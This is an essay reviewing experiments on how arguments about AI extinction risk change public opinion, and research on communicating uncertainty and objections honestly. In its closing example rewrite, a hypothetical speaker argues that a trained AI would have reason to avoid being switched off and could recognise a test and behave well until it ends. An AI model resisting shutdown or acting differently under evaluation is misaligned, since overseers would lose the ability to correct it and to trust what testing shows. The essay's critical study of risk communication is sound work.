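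The experiments were also conducted only in writing. Deep canvassers talk to people in person, as do the relatives and colleagues from whom most people will hear about AI risk. A debater who loses in writing might do better face to face, where a 300-word answer would sound like a lecture.

AI systems may be just as persuasive on this subject. In the UK chats, their lead over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. About half of Americans rated their own knowledge of AI as modest or worse in 2025. In the last of the four experiments, AI systems were also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to the charity Save the Children. A chatbot could well get somebody like Dennis to donate to a campaign against AI. But the experiments measured agreement and donations, so they don't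 show whether he could then answer his neighbour's question about why a computer program would harm anybody.

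## What tests of AI-risk arguments have found

The chatbots and debaters in those experiments argued about British policies. Far fewer researchers have tested arguments about AI risk, and most of their studies are small. One of the most instructive is AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), partly because the results puzzled the people who ran it. The group, which researches how advanced AI may affect the world, polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, with 500 people in the largest.

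Participants first estimated how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or take away much of humanity's power. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again. In the largest round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The mean estimate rose by about 1.3 points.

The same poll might come out differently today, because many more people have now heard of the risk. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of it, has repeatedly asked Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the share who named AI as 7% in December 2022, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The Observatory calls the measure rough and puts more weight on the trend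 than on any single figure. The older tests of AI-risk arguments therefore sampled a public that rarely thought of AI when asked about extinction.

In AI Impacts' polls, whether an argument raised or lowered people's estimates seemed to depend on whether counterarguments appeared below it. In the first round, which listed counterarguments, people often lowered their estimates while saying they found the argument fairly compelling. With counterarguments included, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it. If each person who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur about once in 80 tries. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average. AI Impacts did not randomly assign who saw the counterarguments, so other differences between the rounds may have contributed.

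A lower estimate isn't necessarily a failure if a campaigner wants people to consider the argument, though one who wants higher estimates might conclude that she should leave the counterarguments out. Someone who starts at 30% because of films and headlines may have good reason to come down after first learning what the critics say, or may just have noticed that critics exist. One commenter found it embarrassing, as a human, that counterarguments had reversed the result, and suggested printing a reply to each one. AI Impacts printed no replies, so its polls cannot show what happens when the objections are answered.

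### How much a small shift means

Suppose Marta, the nurse, takes this survey with a slider and sets it at 10%. When she has to set it again two minutes later, she has not changed her mind, but she can't remember exactly where she left it and sets it at 12%. AI Impacts would record her as having raised her estimate.

This probably happened often. AI Impacts collected answers with a slider, a text box or a set of buttons, and people's estimates moved much more in both directions with the slider. People who used the buttons gave lower estimates even before reading an argument. Two of the buttons were "under 1%" and "1–5%", which may have made low answers seem more acceptable.

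If people had merely given unsteady answers, about as many would have moved up as down. The 15% who moved down therefore roughly estimates how many of the 20% who moved up might have done so without being persuaded, which leaves about 5% of all participants. Some of those who moved down may have found the argument weak, so this estimate is inexact. The difference between 20% and 15% could also be due to chance. Among 500 people, about 100 would have moved up and 75 down, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time.

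The mean rise of 1.3 points can also mislead, because a typical reader's level of worry did not change. The mean would have risen by the same amount if one person in twenty had gone up by 26 points and everyone else had stayed the same.

AI Impacts also included a control argument. It introduced this argument, like the others, as a reason advanced AI might threaten humanity, but the text claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. The music argument did better than two of the real arguments at raising estimates. It was also rated the third most compelling, although every argument averaged between 2 and 3. People may have been rating whether the text was believable rather than whether it supported the conclusion, and it is easy to believe that AI will produce a lot of music. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for being compelling and then lowered their estimate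 from 26% to zero.

These results are too imprecise to rank the arguments by how many people they moved. Each argument had about 45 readers in the main round, if AI Impacts divided them evenly. With so few readers, two arguments that were equally good at raising estimates could easily differ by 8 percentage points by chance in the share of people they moved. In these results, the arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of control, such as change happening too fast or people acquiring catastrophic tools. Arguments about AI as a new kind of agent, such as a second intelligent species, raised estimates less.

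The argument from expert opinion came last, though people who warn about AI often rely on it. Americans' relatively poor opinion of AI scientists could be part of the reason. A commenter on the poll offered a different explanation. Participants read that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction, but their own estimates before reading averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. At least half of them had started above the experts' figure. Any of them who fully trusted the experts would have lowered their estimate to 5%, and the poll would have counted this as a failure to persuade.

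The commenter also doubted that the median American really believed there was a one-in-nine chance of extinction, because the world would look very different if they did. In a discussion of *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, a member of the Observatory's team describes the same problem. When asked for a probability, many people just gave a number, sometimes a high one, even if they saw no risk from AI. An argument may therefore change a stated probability that never reflected a belief, or shift someone's view without affecting the number they give.

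### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then interviewed him for about 35 minutes. Kestin raised objections he had gathered from colleagues and from people in AI safety, and Soares replied to them. One objection was that language models learn from human writing and may therefore be better than earlier kinds of AI at interpreting human goals. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

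In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report the answers of 89 people who took the same survey before and after an event attended by about 180. People chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

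| What people said they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Same | Lowered estimate | Mean change (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

*One person who had heard nothing before appears only in the last row.*

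Newcomers moved most, as expected if they were hearing the reasons for the first time. The 20% of experts who moved down were two people, so the apparent reversal at the bottom is weak evidence. Kestin and Soares suggest experts may have been better able to engage with points such as the one about language models. The ranges may also make the changes look bigger than they were. Someone who went from 59% to 61% moved into the next range and is counted as rising 20 points.

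Another weakness of the familiarity measure is that the survey asked about it only after the event. A woman who had learned a lot that evening might underestimate how much she had known beforehand, and one who had learned nothing might overestimate it. That would produce some of the pattern in the table even if both had arrived with the same knowledge.

Kestin and Soares report strong statistical support for the overall rise, with a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 (83%) raised it. The ratio means that this result is 3,734 times as likely if each change had that 83% chance of being upward as it is if each had a 50% chance. The ratio shows convincingly that the rise was not luck, but it does not show what caused it. It would be the same if those 29 people had raised their answers to be polite to the speaker.

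The organisers had no control group, such as people who had asked for a ticket but lost a lottery for places, so they could not isolate the effect of the event. The attendees had also chosen to come, and they were already very worried. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters who saw the same statement in 2023. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey. If people who disliked the talk were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the average rise is too high.

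Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, so he had an interest in the result. The paper includes the questions and discusses most of its limitations, including that people may have felt pressure to report higher estimates. Anonymous answers reduce that pressure but don't remove it.

Participants also became more confident in their estimates, from an average of 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Confidence rose most, by 0.80, among those who had heard only a little before. People who raised their estimates also tended to gain confidence, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign that these participants had gained clarity and updated their beliefs. But an hour with a fluent and certain speaker can also make a newcomer overconfident. A survey like this one would have recorded little benefit from Marta's evening of reading, which left her undecided.

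Hearing objections reversed the effect in AI Impacts' polls but not at Harvard, possibly because someone at Harvard was there to answer them. The two studies also differed in audience, message length and date, so comparing them cannot show whether this was the reason.

### Asking the same people twice

In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory used a similar before-and-after design to test news coverage. It ran ten surveys, each of 50 people, in the United States and the Netherlands. Everyone in a survey read the same article or watched the same video about AI and extinction. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it 4.8 points more than articles did.

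That is a much larger rise than AI Impacts found, but the surveys had no control group. Participants answered the same question before and after watching or reading something with a plain message, so they could easily guess what answer the researchers hoped for. They were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. One reader warned that the site's users lean liberal and educated, and said that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden.

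The other main result was that awareness increased in 40% of participants, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item they had read or watched. The Observatory counted awareness as increased if a person added AI to a list of likely causes of extinction or moved it up the list. It counted moves down the list as no effect, so the figure could never be negative. Scored this way, AI Impacts' main poll would have shown an effect in 20% of people, and the 15% who went the other way would have counted as no effect. Participants had also just read or watched something about AI and extinction, so putting AI on the list shows mainly that they had been paying attention.

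In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven news items. The results, reported in *AI X-risk in the News*, suggest that trusted outlets have more effect. For items from *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *Time*, more than 80% of participants had at least some trust in the outlet, and awareness increased in about half. For two items from Fox News, 55% and 62% had at least some trust in the outlet, and awareness increased in about 30%.

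Each outlet came with a different article or video, however, so the surveys cannot separate trust in the outlet from the quality of the item. The outlet's name cannot explain why two articles from *Time* had different effects. The one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, raised the mean estimate of extinction risk by 11 points, the most of any item. The one by Barten and Yampolskiy raised it by about 4 points, tied with the Fox News article for the smallest increase.

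A pilot study by Noah Wilson shows that results can depend heavily on the question asked. Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, gave each of 100 Americans one of four texts that took about three minutes to read. One text reported experts' concerns, one explained how AI systems can take their goals too literally, one used an analogy for superintelligence, and one told a story in which people gradually lose control. Afterwards, 79% said the text had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation.

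Wilson concludes that opinion is highly tractable, but he asked people whether their opinions had changed without recording those opinions beforehand. When AI Impacts asked the same question twice to measure change, about two-thirds of people gave the same answer both times. The two studies used different texts, but people who have just read a warning may well report that it affected them, out of politeness or because they think it should have. Twenty of Wilson's 100 participants were also friends and relatives, and his acknowledgements mention months of talking to friends and family about AI risk. The story about gradual loss of control had the highest average effect, and the text on literal goals had the lowest. Wilson notes that with 25 people per text, these differences could be due to chance.

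### Fearful and hopeful articles

Comparing people who read a message with similar people who did not avoids several of these problems. For her Oxford master's dissertation, which she described on the Effective Altruism Forum, Johanna randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. One group read nothing about AI risk. The other three read articles explaining that AI was advancing fast and might cause a catastrophe, either through misuse by bad actors or by getting out of control. The fearful article gave only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

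The fearful article raised readers' assessment of the risk most and the hopeful article least. On a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high), 9% of those who read the fearful article chose 7 for existential risk, compared with 2% of the control group. They were a third as likely as the control group to choose 1. But readers found the fearful article less credible, which appears to have reduced its effect.

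All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the three groups did not differ significantly. The fearful article increased support the most for a proposed six-month pause in some AI development. Readers of the fearful or hopeful article were slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information and start a conversation about the risks.

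The experiment is only weak evidence that a speaker should frighten people if she wants a pause and reassure them if she wants regulation. As a member of the Observatory pointed out, it used one article for each emotion, so something else about the articles may have caused the differences. The hopeful article described ways to reduce the risk, and Johanna found that readers supported regulation more if they thought it would work. Readers may therefore have supported regulation because of that information rather than because they felt hopeful.

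Johanna also concludes that fear drove support for a pause, because people who felt more afraid were more likely to support one. But she randomly assigned only the articles, and people who already thought AI dangerous would probably have felt more fear while reading and wanted a pause anyway. This was her first study of this kind, done in one summer, and she acknowledges that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

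### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Many critics accept that people can be made to worry about extinction but argue that this does harm. They say a dramatic, speculative danger draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as reproducing social biases or spreading misinformation, and that this suits technology companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom.

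Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like those in the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

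Headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on ratings of present harms, compared with the control group, was less consistent.

| Rating of AI's present harms | Experiment and scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
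| Capability | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they were testing many hypotheses, some of which would appear to be supported by chance. Six of the seven differences are positive, whereas critics who fear distraction would expect negative ones. The exception is a drop of 0.42 in how severe people thought present harms would be, with a *p*-value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The drop did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger.

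The evidence therefore leans against the claim that discussing long-term AI risks distracts people from present ones, but the paper's title is more definite than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi themselves describe as mixed. They found no consistent sign of distraction, which does not prove there is none. The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes further and treats the experiments as proof that the claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

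A rating scale can also miss distraction, because a person can give every harm a high score. Newspaper front pages and parliamentary time are limited, so more of either for one risk may mean less for another. Critics who worry about distraction often have this competition in mind, and showing individuals five headlines cannot rule it out. Rankings would test it more closely, since they force people to choose. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings and recorded whether participants signed a petition for responsible AI development, but they base their conclusion about distraction on the ratings.

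Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Reading about extinction did not change that order. Participants expected the two kinds of harm to have about equal impact if they occurred. Almost anyone who took extinction literally would rate it as more serious than biased hiring software, so people may not have taken it literally, or the scale may have left too little room at the top to show the difference.

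### Messages that people say would make them act

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports on a poll of 3,008 registered US voters taken in late May and early June 2026. About 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of those who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten left AI out of their top two.

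Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans messages on six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. There were three messages per theme, written to be similar in length. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the 18 messages and chose the most and the least compelling.

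Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children, whose scores varied least between messages. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, although they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The method, known as maximum difference scaling, is good at separating messages that people would otherwise all rate as quite important. But its scores are only relative, so they don't show whether any theme, even the one ranked first or last, would move people to act. Nobody in the test signed a petition or wrote to a politician. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own job as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

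Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that had made its user doubt what was real, scored low enough to pull down the average for the whole theme. Without it, mental health would have averaged zero, meaning that people chose its messages as best about as often as worst. A single weak message could have hurt existential risk in the same way, though last place across so many groups suggests a broader problem with the theme.

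Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for that problem: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. All three are plausible, but the test did not compare them. It would have produced the same ranking if people had thought extinction less likely than losing their jobs, or had not seen what a petition could do about it.

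Above all, the test measured how well messages could mobilize people, not whether they would get people to consider an argument. Someone might pick the message about jobs because they can imagine phoning their representative about it, even though they found the extinction message more interesting and would have listened for an hour to somebody who could explain it. A campaign that wants phone calls can use the result almost directly, but a researcher learns very little from it about whether people will examine the case for existential risk.

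The test also took place before the Hugging Face break-in, which gave people a real incident to picture. Conservatives and liberals in Engagious' second round of focus groups heard about the break-in as part of a longer script. The script began with problems people already recognised, including jobs, data centres and harm to children, then covered the break-in, catastrophic risks and, finally, proposals for regulation. Engagious thinks people were willing to listen to the later parts because they were concerned about the present problems. This is a guess, because Engagious did not test the same material in another order, but the script offers an alternative to choosing between jobs and extinction as a topic.

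The focus groups also suggest that people don't respond to every argument that touches their own lives. Participants in the first round were unimpressed by the claim that AI makes people dumber, because those who used it did not think this was happening to them. They worried about children instead. In the second round, Engagious replaced that claim with the charge that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. Participants also heard a script in favour of AI and doubted many of its promises about health, food and the economy. Their reaction to the warnings is a little more informative because they did not agree with everything they heard.

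### Which outcomes the studies measured

None of these studies checked whether people could restate the argument afterwards. AI Impacts asked participants whether they had understood it, but people can wrongly believe they have. Only AI Impacts and Engagious collected much feedback on the reasons in participants' own words. All the studies measured responses in the same sitting as the message, so none shows whether any change lasted.

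| Study | Attention | Understanding | Consideration | Belief | Priority | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | No | Self-rated | Written comments | Yes | No | No |
| Kestin and Soares | No | No | No | Yes | Whether the risk should be a global priority | No |
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2022 and 2023 | Whether people named AI | No | No | Yes | No | Likelihood of voting for a moratorium (2023 only) |
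| Wilson | Time spent | No | No | Self-reported change | No | No |
| Johanna | No | No | No | Yes | No | Intention to read and talk about the risk |
| Hoes and Gilardi | No | No | No | Yes | Rankings | Petition |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | No | No | No | No | No | Which messages people found most likely to prompt it |
| Engagious | No | No | Spoken reactions | Reactions to each passage | No | No |

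## How uncertainty and counterarguments affect trust

Suppose a speaker tells Marta, the nurse, "AI will probably kill everyone." She can do little with this claim except believe it or not. She doesn't know whether "probably" means 55% or 95%, or whether he means this decade or this century. He hasn't given her any reasons to examine or told her what other people in the field think.

To judge a claim about AI risk, a listener needs to know exactly what the speaker is claiming, why he believes it and how good his evidence is. She also needs to know the best case against the claim and what would convince him that he was wrong. Each of these gives her another way to reject his conclusion, so a speaker who wants agreement may be tempted to leave them out.

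In *Five rules for evidence communication*, Blastland, Freeman and colleagues (2020) argue that experts should include uncertainty and counterarguments. The five researchers, among them the statistician David Spiegelhalter, wanted to help people understand what is known without leading them to a particular decision. They accept that persuasive techniques often work, but ask whether experts in the coronavirus pandemic were always open about unknowns, conflicts of interest, inconvenient data and their own values.

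The first rule in Plus' *Be clear be trustworthy*, part of a writing guide, is to inform, not persuade. A speaker who follows it includes what listeners need to make up their own minds, and would leave out an anecdote that frightens people but teaches them nothing.

Offering balance without false balance means giving each side room in proportion to the evidence for it. *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?* (Freeman, Tanase and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that shows how easily this goes wrong. Participants read that a heart operation helps 75% of patients. They chose the operation less often if they also read one positive and one negative testimonial from patients than if they read three positive and one negative, which matched the 75% success rate.

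Speakers should also disclose uncertainties and, separately, state the quality of the evidence, since a poll, for example, can have a small margin of error even if its sample was badly chosen. The last rule is to inoculate listeners against misinformation by warning them about a misleading claim before they hear it. Someone explaining AI risk might say early on that the argument does not depend on machines coming to hate people.

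According to Plus, speakers have to be trustworthy rather than expect an audience to trust them. This is partly a moral point, but the rules also have a practical justification. The Publication Plan's *Key principles for better evidence communication* (2021) warns that leaving out important information can damage trust in research. Many experts, however, have feared that admitting uncertainty would make them look incompetent.

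### A range of numbers and a vague warning

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested that fear in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, using four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. Three of the four researchers also helped write the five rules, so they had some reason to hope that openness would do no harm.

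In the first experiment, people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Those who read about unemployment learned that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were out of work. One group read only this estimate. Another also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third also read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The researchers later combined the results of all four online experiments. The table gives the differences from the group that saw no uncertainty, in standard deviations.

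| What readers saw besides the estimate | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A range of numbers | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03, not distinguishable from zero |
| A statement in words | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

If scores follow a bell curve, there is about a 65% chance that a randomly chosen reader of the statement in words would trust the number less than a randomly chosen reader of the bare estimate. For a reader of the range, the chance would be 54%.

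Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable, since people who had thought it was exact learned that it was not. The statement in words probably reduced trust more because readers had to guess how much "somewhat" was. The word "uncertainty" may also have put them off. In the third experiment, a version that mentioned "a range around this figure" without that word did not significantly reduce trust. Calling the number "estimated" didn't reduce trust either, but readers of that version didn't notice that the number was uncertain.

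The width of the range mattered little. In the second experiment, halving or doubling it barely changed how uncertain the number seemed. In the third, readers learned that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, and even so wide a range did not measurably reduce their trust in the figure. A speaker therefore has no strong reason to hide a very wide range, but should explain that it is wide, because listeners may not realise.

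The fourth experiment used migration figures, a more divisive subject. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures and the officials less, but they reacted to uncertainty in the same way as everyone else. In a live news story on the BBC website, the researchers added the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment rate of 3.9%. Readers found the rate slightly less certain but trusted it and the statisticians behind it about as much as before.

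*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same among 10,519 people, using COVID-19 statistics. Giving a range may have slightly reduced trust in the number but did not affect trust in the source. These averages can hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, reports that 25–49% of people in several studies took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

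### An uncertain fact, divided experts and an unsure speaker

Listeners may not know what a range for the chance of an AI catastrophe means. A range for the unemployment rate shows how far off the measurement might be, and a larger survey would narrow it. Nobody can survey the future, so a range for the chance of a catastrophe must mean something else.

A range of "0 to 99%" for AI risk might describe a disagreement, such as the gap between Roman Yampolskiy's 99% and Yann LeCun's near-zero, but it is not a margin of error. Both men may be sure of themselves, and they cannot both be judging the evidence well. A listener needs their reasons much more than the midpoint of their estimates.

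A range might also describe how unsure one speaker is of his own estimate. Someone who says 50% about a coin toss can be certain that 50% is right. If he says 50% about AI because he has no idea, a single good argument might move him to 20% or 80%, so Marta should treat that estimate as much easier to revise.

Disagreement among experts can reduce trust in a speaker. In the experiment reported in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, people read about a scientist who made a claim and somebody who disputed it. They trusted the scientist 0.39 standard deviations less when the critic was an expert on the subject than when the critic's expertise was unrelated. They trusted the scientist slightly more, by 0.15 standard deviations, when the critic had a vested interest. Only people with greater scientific literacy responded to the critic's expertise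 or vested interest, so a speaker who mentions a critic should probably explain what the critic is expert in.

The evidence on speakers who admit their own limits comes from five studies with 2,034 Americans, published in *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2025). Intellectual humility means being aware that one's knowledge and beliefs may be limited or wrong. In one experiment, 317 people read about Susan Moore, an invented scientist working on treatments for long COVID. A colleague described her as "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something" in one version and "not afraid to assert what she knows" in another.

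Readers rated Dr Moore's trustworthiness at 6.43 out of 7 in the humble version of the article and 5.62 in the arrogant version, a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. A neutral article with no remarks of either kind scored 6.17, which Koetke and colleagues could not statistically distinguish from the humble version's score. Most of the gap therefore arose because seeming arrogant lowered trust. In a second experiment, about a psychologist, the humble version scored higher than the neutral one. In a third, about a climate scientist, 36% of the humble version's readers asked for information on a plant-rich diet, compared with 21% of the arrogant version's readers.

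In these experiments, somebody else vouched for the scientist's humility, which a speaker can't easily arrange. As Koetke told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2024), "Saying that you're so humble is not a very humble thing to do." In the fifth study, the researchers therefore gave 679 people an interview about the benefit of taking a break from social media. In one version the scientist showed humility in his or her own words, and the other version was neutral.

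| What the scientist talked about | How humble the scientist seemed | Trust in the scientist (out of 7) | Belief in the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral interview | 3.70 | 6.05 | 5.39 |
| Personal humility, such as changing one's mind or sharing credit | 3.97 | 6.17 | 5.32 |
| Limits of the methods | 3.82 | 6.15 | 5.02 |
| Limits of the results | 3.93 | 6.28 | 4.89 |

Trust in the scientist did not differ significantly between the four interviews, perhaps because it was near the top of the scale in all of them. Belief in the research fell by about half a standard deviation when the scientist explained the limits of the results, and by somewhat less when the scientist explained the limits of the methods.

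Koetke and colleagues say that these two approaches backfired, which is right if the aim was to make people believe the findings. But learning that a finding may not apply to everybody is a good reason to be less sure of it, so some of the drop in belief may have been a reasonable response. The study cannot show whether people lowered their belief by the right amount. Motta, a researcher, told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette that people hear the word "limitation" and assume the study must be bad. If so, they lowered their belief too much.

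Personal humility had no such drawback. A speaker on AI could show it by saying what he expected five years ago and where he was wrong. This would also help listeners estimate how often he raises false alarms. However, the studies covered only medicine, psychology and climate science, and the public already has a lower opinion of AI scientists.

### Naming an objection and answering it

A speaker who admits doubt usually has to mention the other side's arguments too. Researchers call a message that mentions opposing arguments two-sided. It is refutational if it also answers them and nonrefutational if it does not. Daniel O'Keefe, who studies persuasion, combined the results of experiments that compared each kind with a one-sided message. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) reports these results alongside his earlier reviews of other practices that a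 fair-minded arguer ought to follow. The last column converts each correlation into the comparison used for the unemployment figures, assuming equal groups.

| What the message included | Experiments | Correlation with persuasion | How often its reader would be more persuaded than a reader of the version without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections, with answers | 42 | +0.08 | 55% |
| Objections, without answers | 65 | −0.05 | 47% |
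| An explicit conclusion | 17 | +0.10 | 56% |
| A specific conclusion instead of a general one | 18 | +0.10 | 56% |
| The sources of its information | 13 | +0.07 | 54% |
| Fully spelled-out arguments | 18 | +0.14 | 58% |

O'Keefe asked whether arguing well conflicts with arguing persuasively, and on these points it mostly doesn't. The effects are small, and an average over dozens of experiments may not hold for a particular message. But the results give campaigners little reason to be vague about their conclusions or to hide their sources.

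Raising an objection without answering it can hurt a speaker because it gives listeners a reason to disagree and nothing to weigh against it. They may also infer that the speaker has no reply. Answering the objection shows them that the speaker has thought about it.

This could explain why estimates of the risk tended to fall when AI Impacts printed counterarguments below its arguments without replies, which made them nonrefutational two-sided messages. But O'Keefe found that unanswered objections make a message slightly less persuasive than it would otherwise be, whereas three-quarters of the AI Impacts participants who changed their estimate lowered it. That is a much larger effect, so the missing replies were probably not the only cause.

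The advice to answer objections doesn't cover objections that have no good answer. A speaker who wants only to persuade should leave those out, but the rules of Blastland and colleagues require him to mention them if they matter to the listener's decision. If O'Keefe's average applies, mentioning them will make him only a little less persuasive.

### A story written not to persuade

Full arguments that include objections and uncertainty ranges can be dull. Writers traditionally use a story to hold people's attention, but Blastland and colleagues warn against neat narratives. Freeman and two of her colleagues from the Winton Centre at Cambridge, with another researcher, tried to write a story that would hold people's attention without swaying their judgement.

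Freeman and colleagues invented a disease, a new drug for it called BenoZenad, and an older drug to compare it with. All 1,309 participants, recruited in the UK, received the same facts about benefits and risks. Some read them as bullet points, and the others read a "process narrative" in which a journalist looks into the drug on behalf of a friend who has the disease. She describes how she found things out and gives no verdict. The researchers kept strongly emotional language out of both versions and tested them in two pilot studies first.

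Readers of the story found it a little more engaging (0.12 standard deviations) and remembered slightly more, answering 5.80 of ten factual questions correctly compared with 5.55. They did no better on comprehension questions when they could look back at the text. They did not think the story was trying harder to persuade them.

The story nevertheless made its readers less inclined to approve the drug. Their approval averaged 58.4 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 63.1 for readers of the bullet points. They rated the benefits about the same but the risks higher.

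Freeman and colleagues suspect that story readers were more cautious because of a slip in the wording. The bullet points mentioned "a significant difference in the risk of blindness", while the story listed blindness among the most common serious side effects, which is easier to understand. Story readers may therefore have understood a fact that the others missed. However, 34.4% of story readers wrongly said in the memory test that nobody had reported blindness as a side effect, compared with 27.5% of bullet-point readers, which fits badly with this explanation. The other possibility is that the friend's illness made the danger feel more real.

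Whatever the cause, people who tried to write neutrally moved their readers by nearly five points, and the readers did not notice. Listeners' sense that they are not being influenced is therefore poor evidence that they aren't. An AI researcher who tells the story of how she came to worry should expect it both to help people follow her reasons and to sway their opinions.

### Rewriting "AI will probably kill everyone"

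Here is how a speaker might expand that sentence for Marta. The speaker and his numbers are invented, except for the estimates he attributes to other people.

> "I think AI will probably kill everyone this century if companies keep building more capable systems the way they do now. By 'probably' I mean about 60%, and I could see myself defending anything from 40% to 80%. Nobody has measured this, so the estimate is my judgement. Companies train these systems rather than writing them line by line, and nobody can yet reliably tell what a trained system will aim for. Nearly any aim gives it a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it doesn't hate us. If it's also better than we are at planning and at breaking into computers, I don't expect us to stop it. Experts are badly split. Roman Yampolskiy says 99%, Yann LeCun says practically zero, and plenty of others would say something like 5%,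 so I'm well above many people who know the field. The best objection I've heard is that engineers find the faults in a new technology and fix them, and they may do it again. But they have to notice the fault while they can still turn the system off, and a system that can recognise a test could behave well until the test is over. If several independent groups showed they could read a system's aims reliably, I'd come down to about 15%."

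He still thinks the worst is more likely than not, so he hasn't softened the claim. If he privately put the probability at 10%, the original sentence would have been false and he would have to give it up.

The 5% figure is meant to avoid false balance. If Marta knew only Yampolskiy's and LeCun's views, she might think the field was evenly divided between the two extremes. AI Impacts used this figure as an example when it described expert opinion to its participants, but a proper survey result would be better.

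The last sentence gives Marta the most to work with. Suppose he thinks there is a 25% chance that researchers will learn to read a system's aims in time. If they succeed, he puts the risk at 15%. For his overall figure to be 60%, he must put it at 75% if they fail:

0.25 × 15% + 0.75 × 75% = 60%

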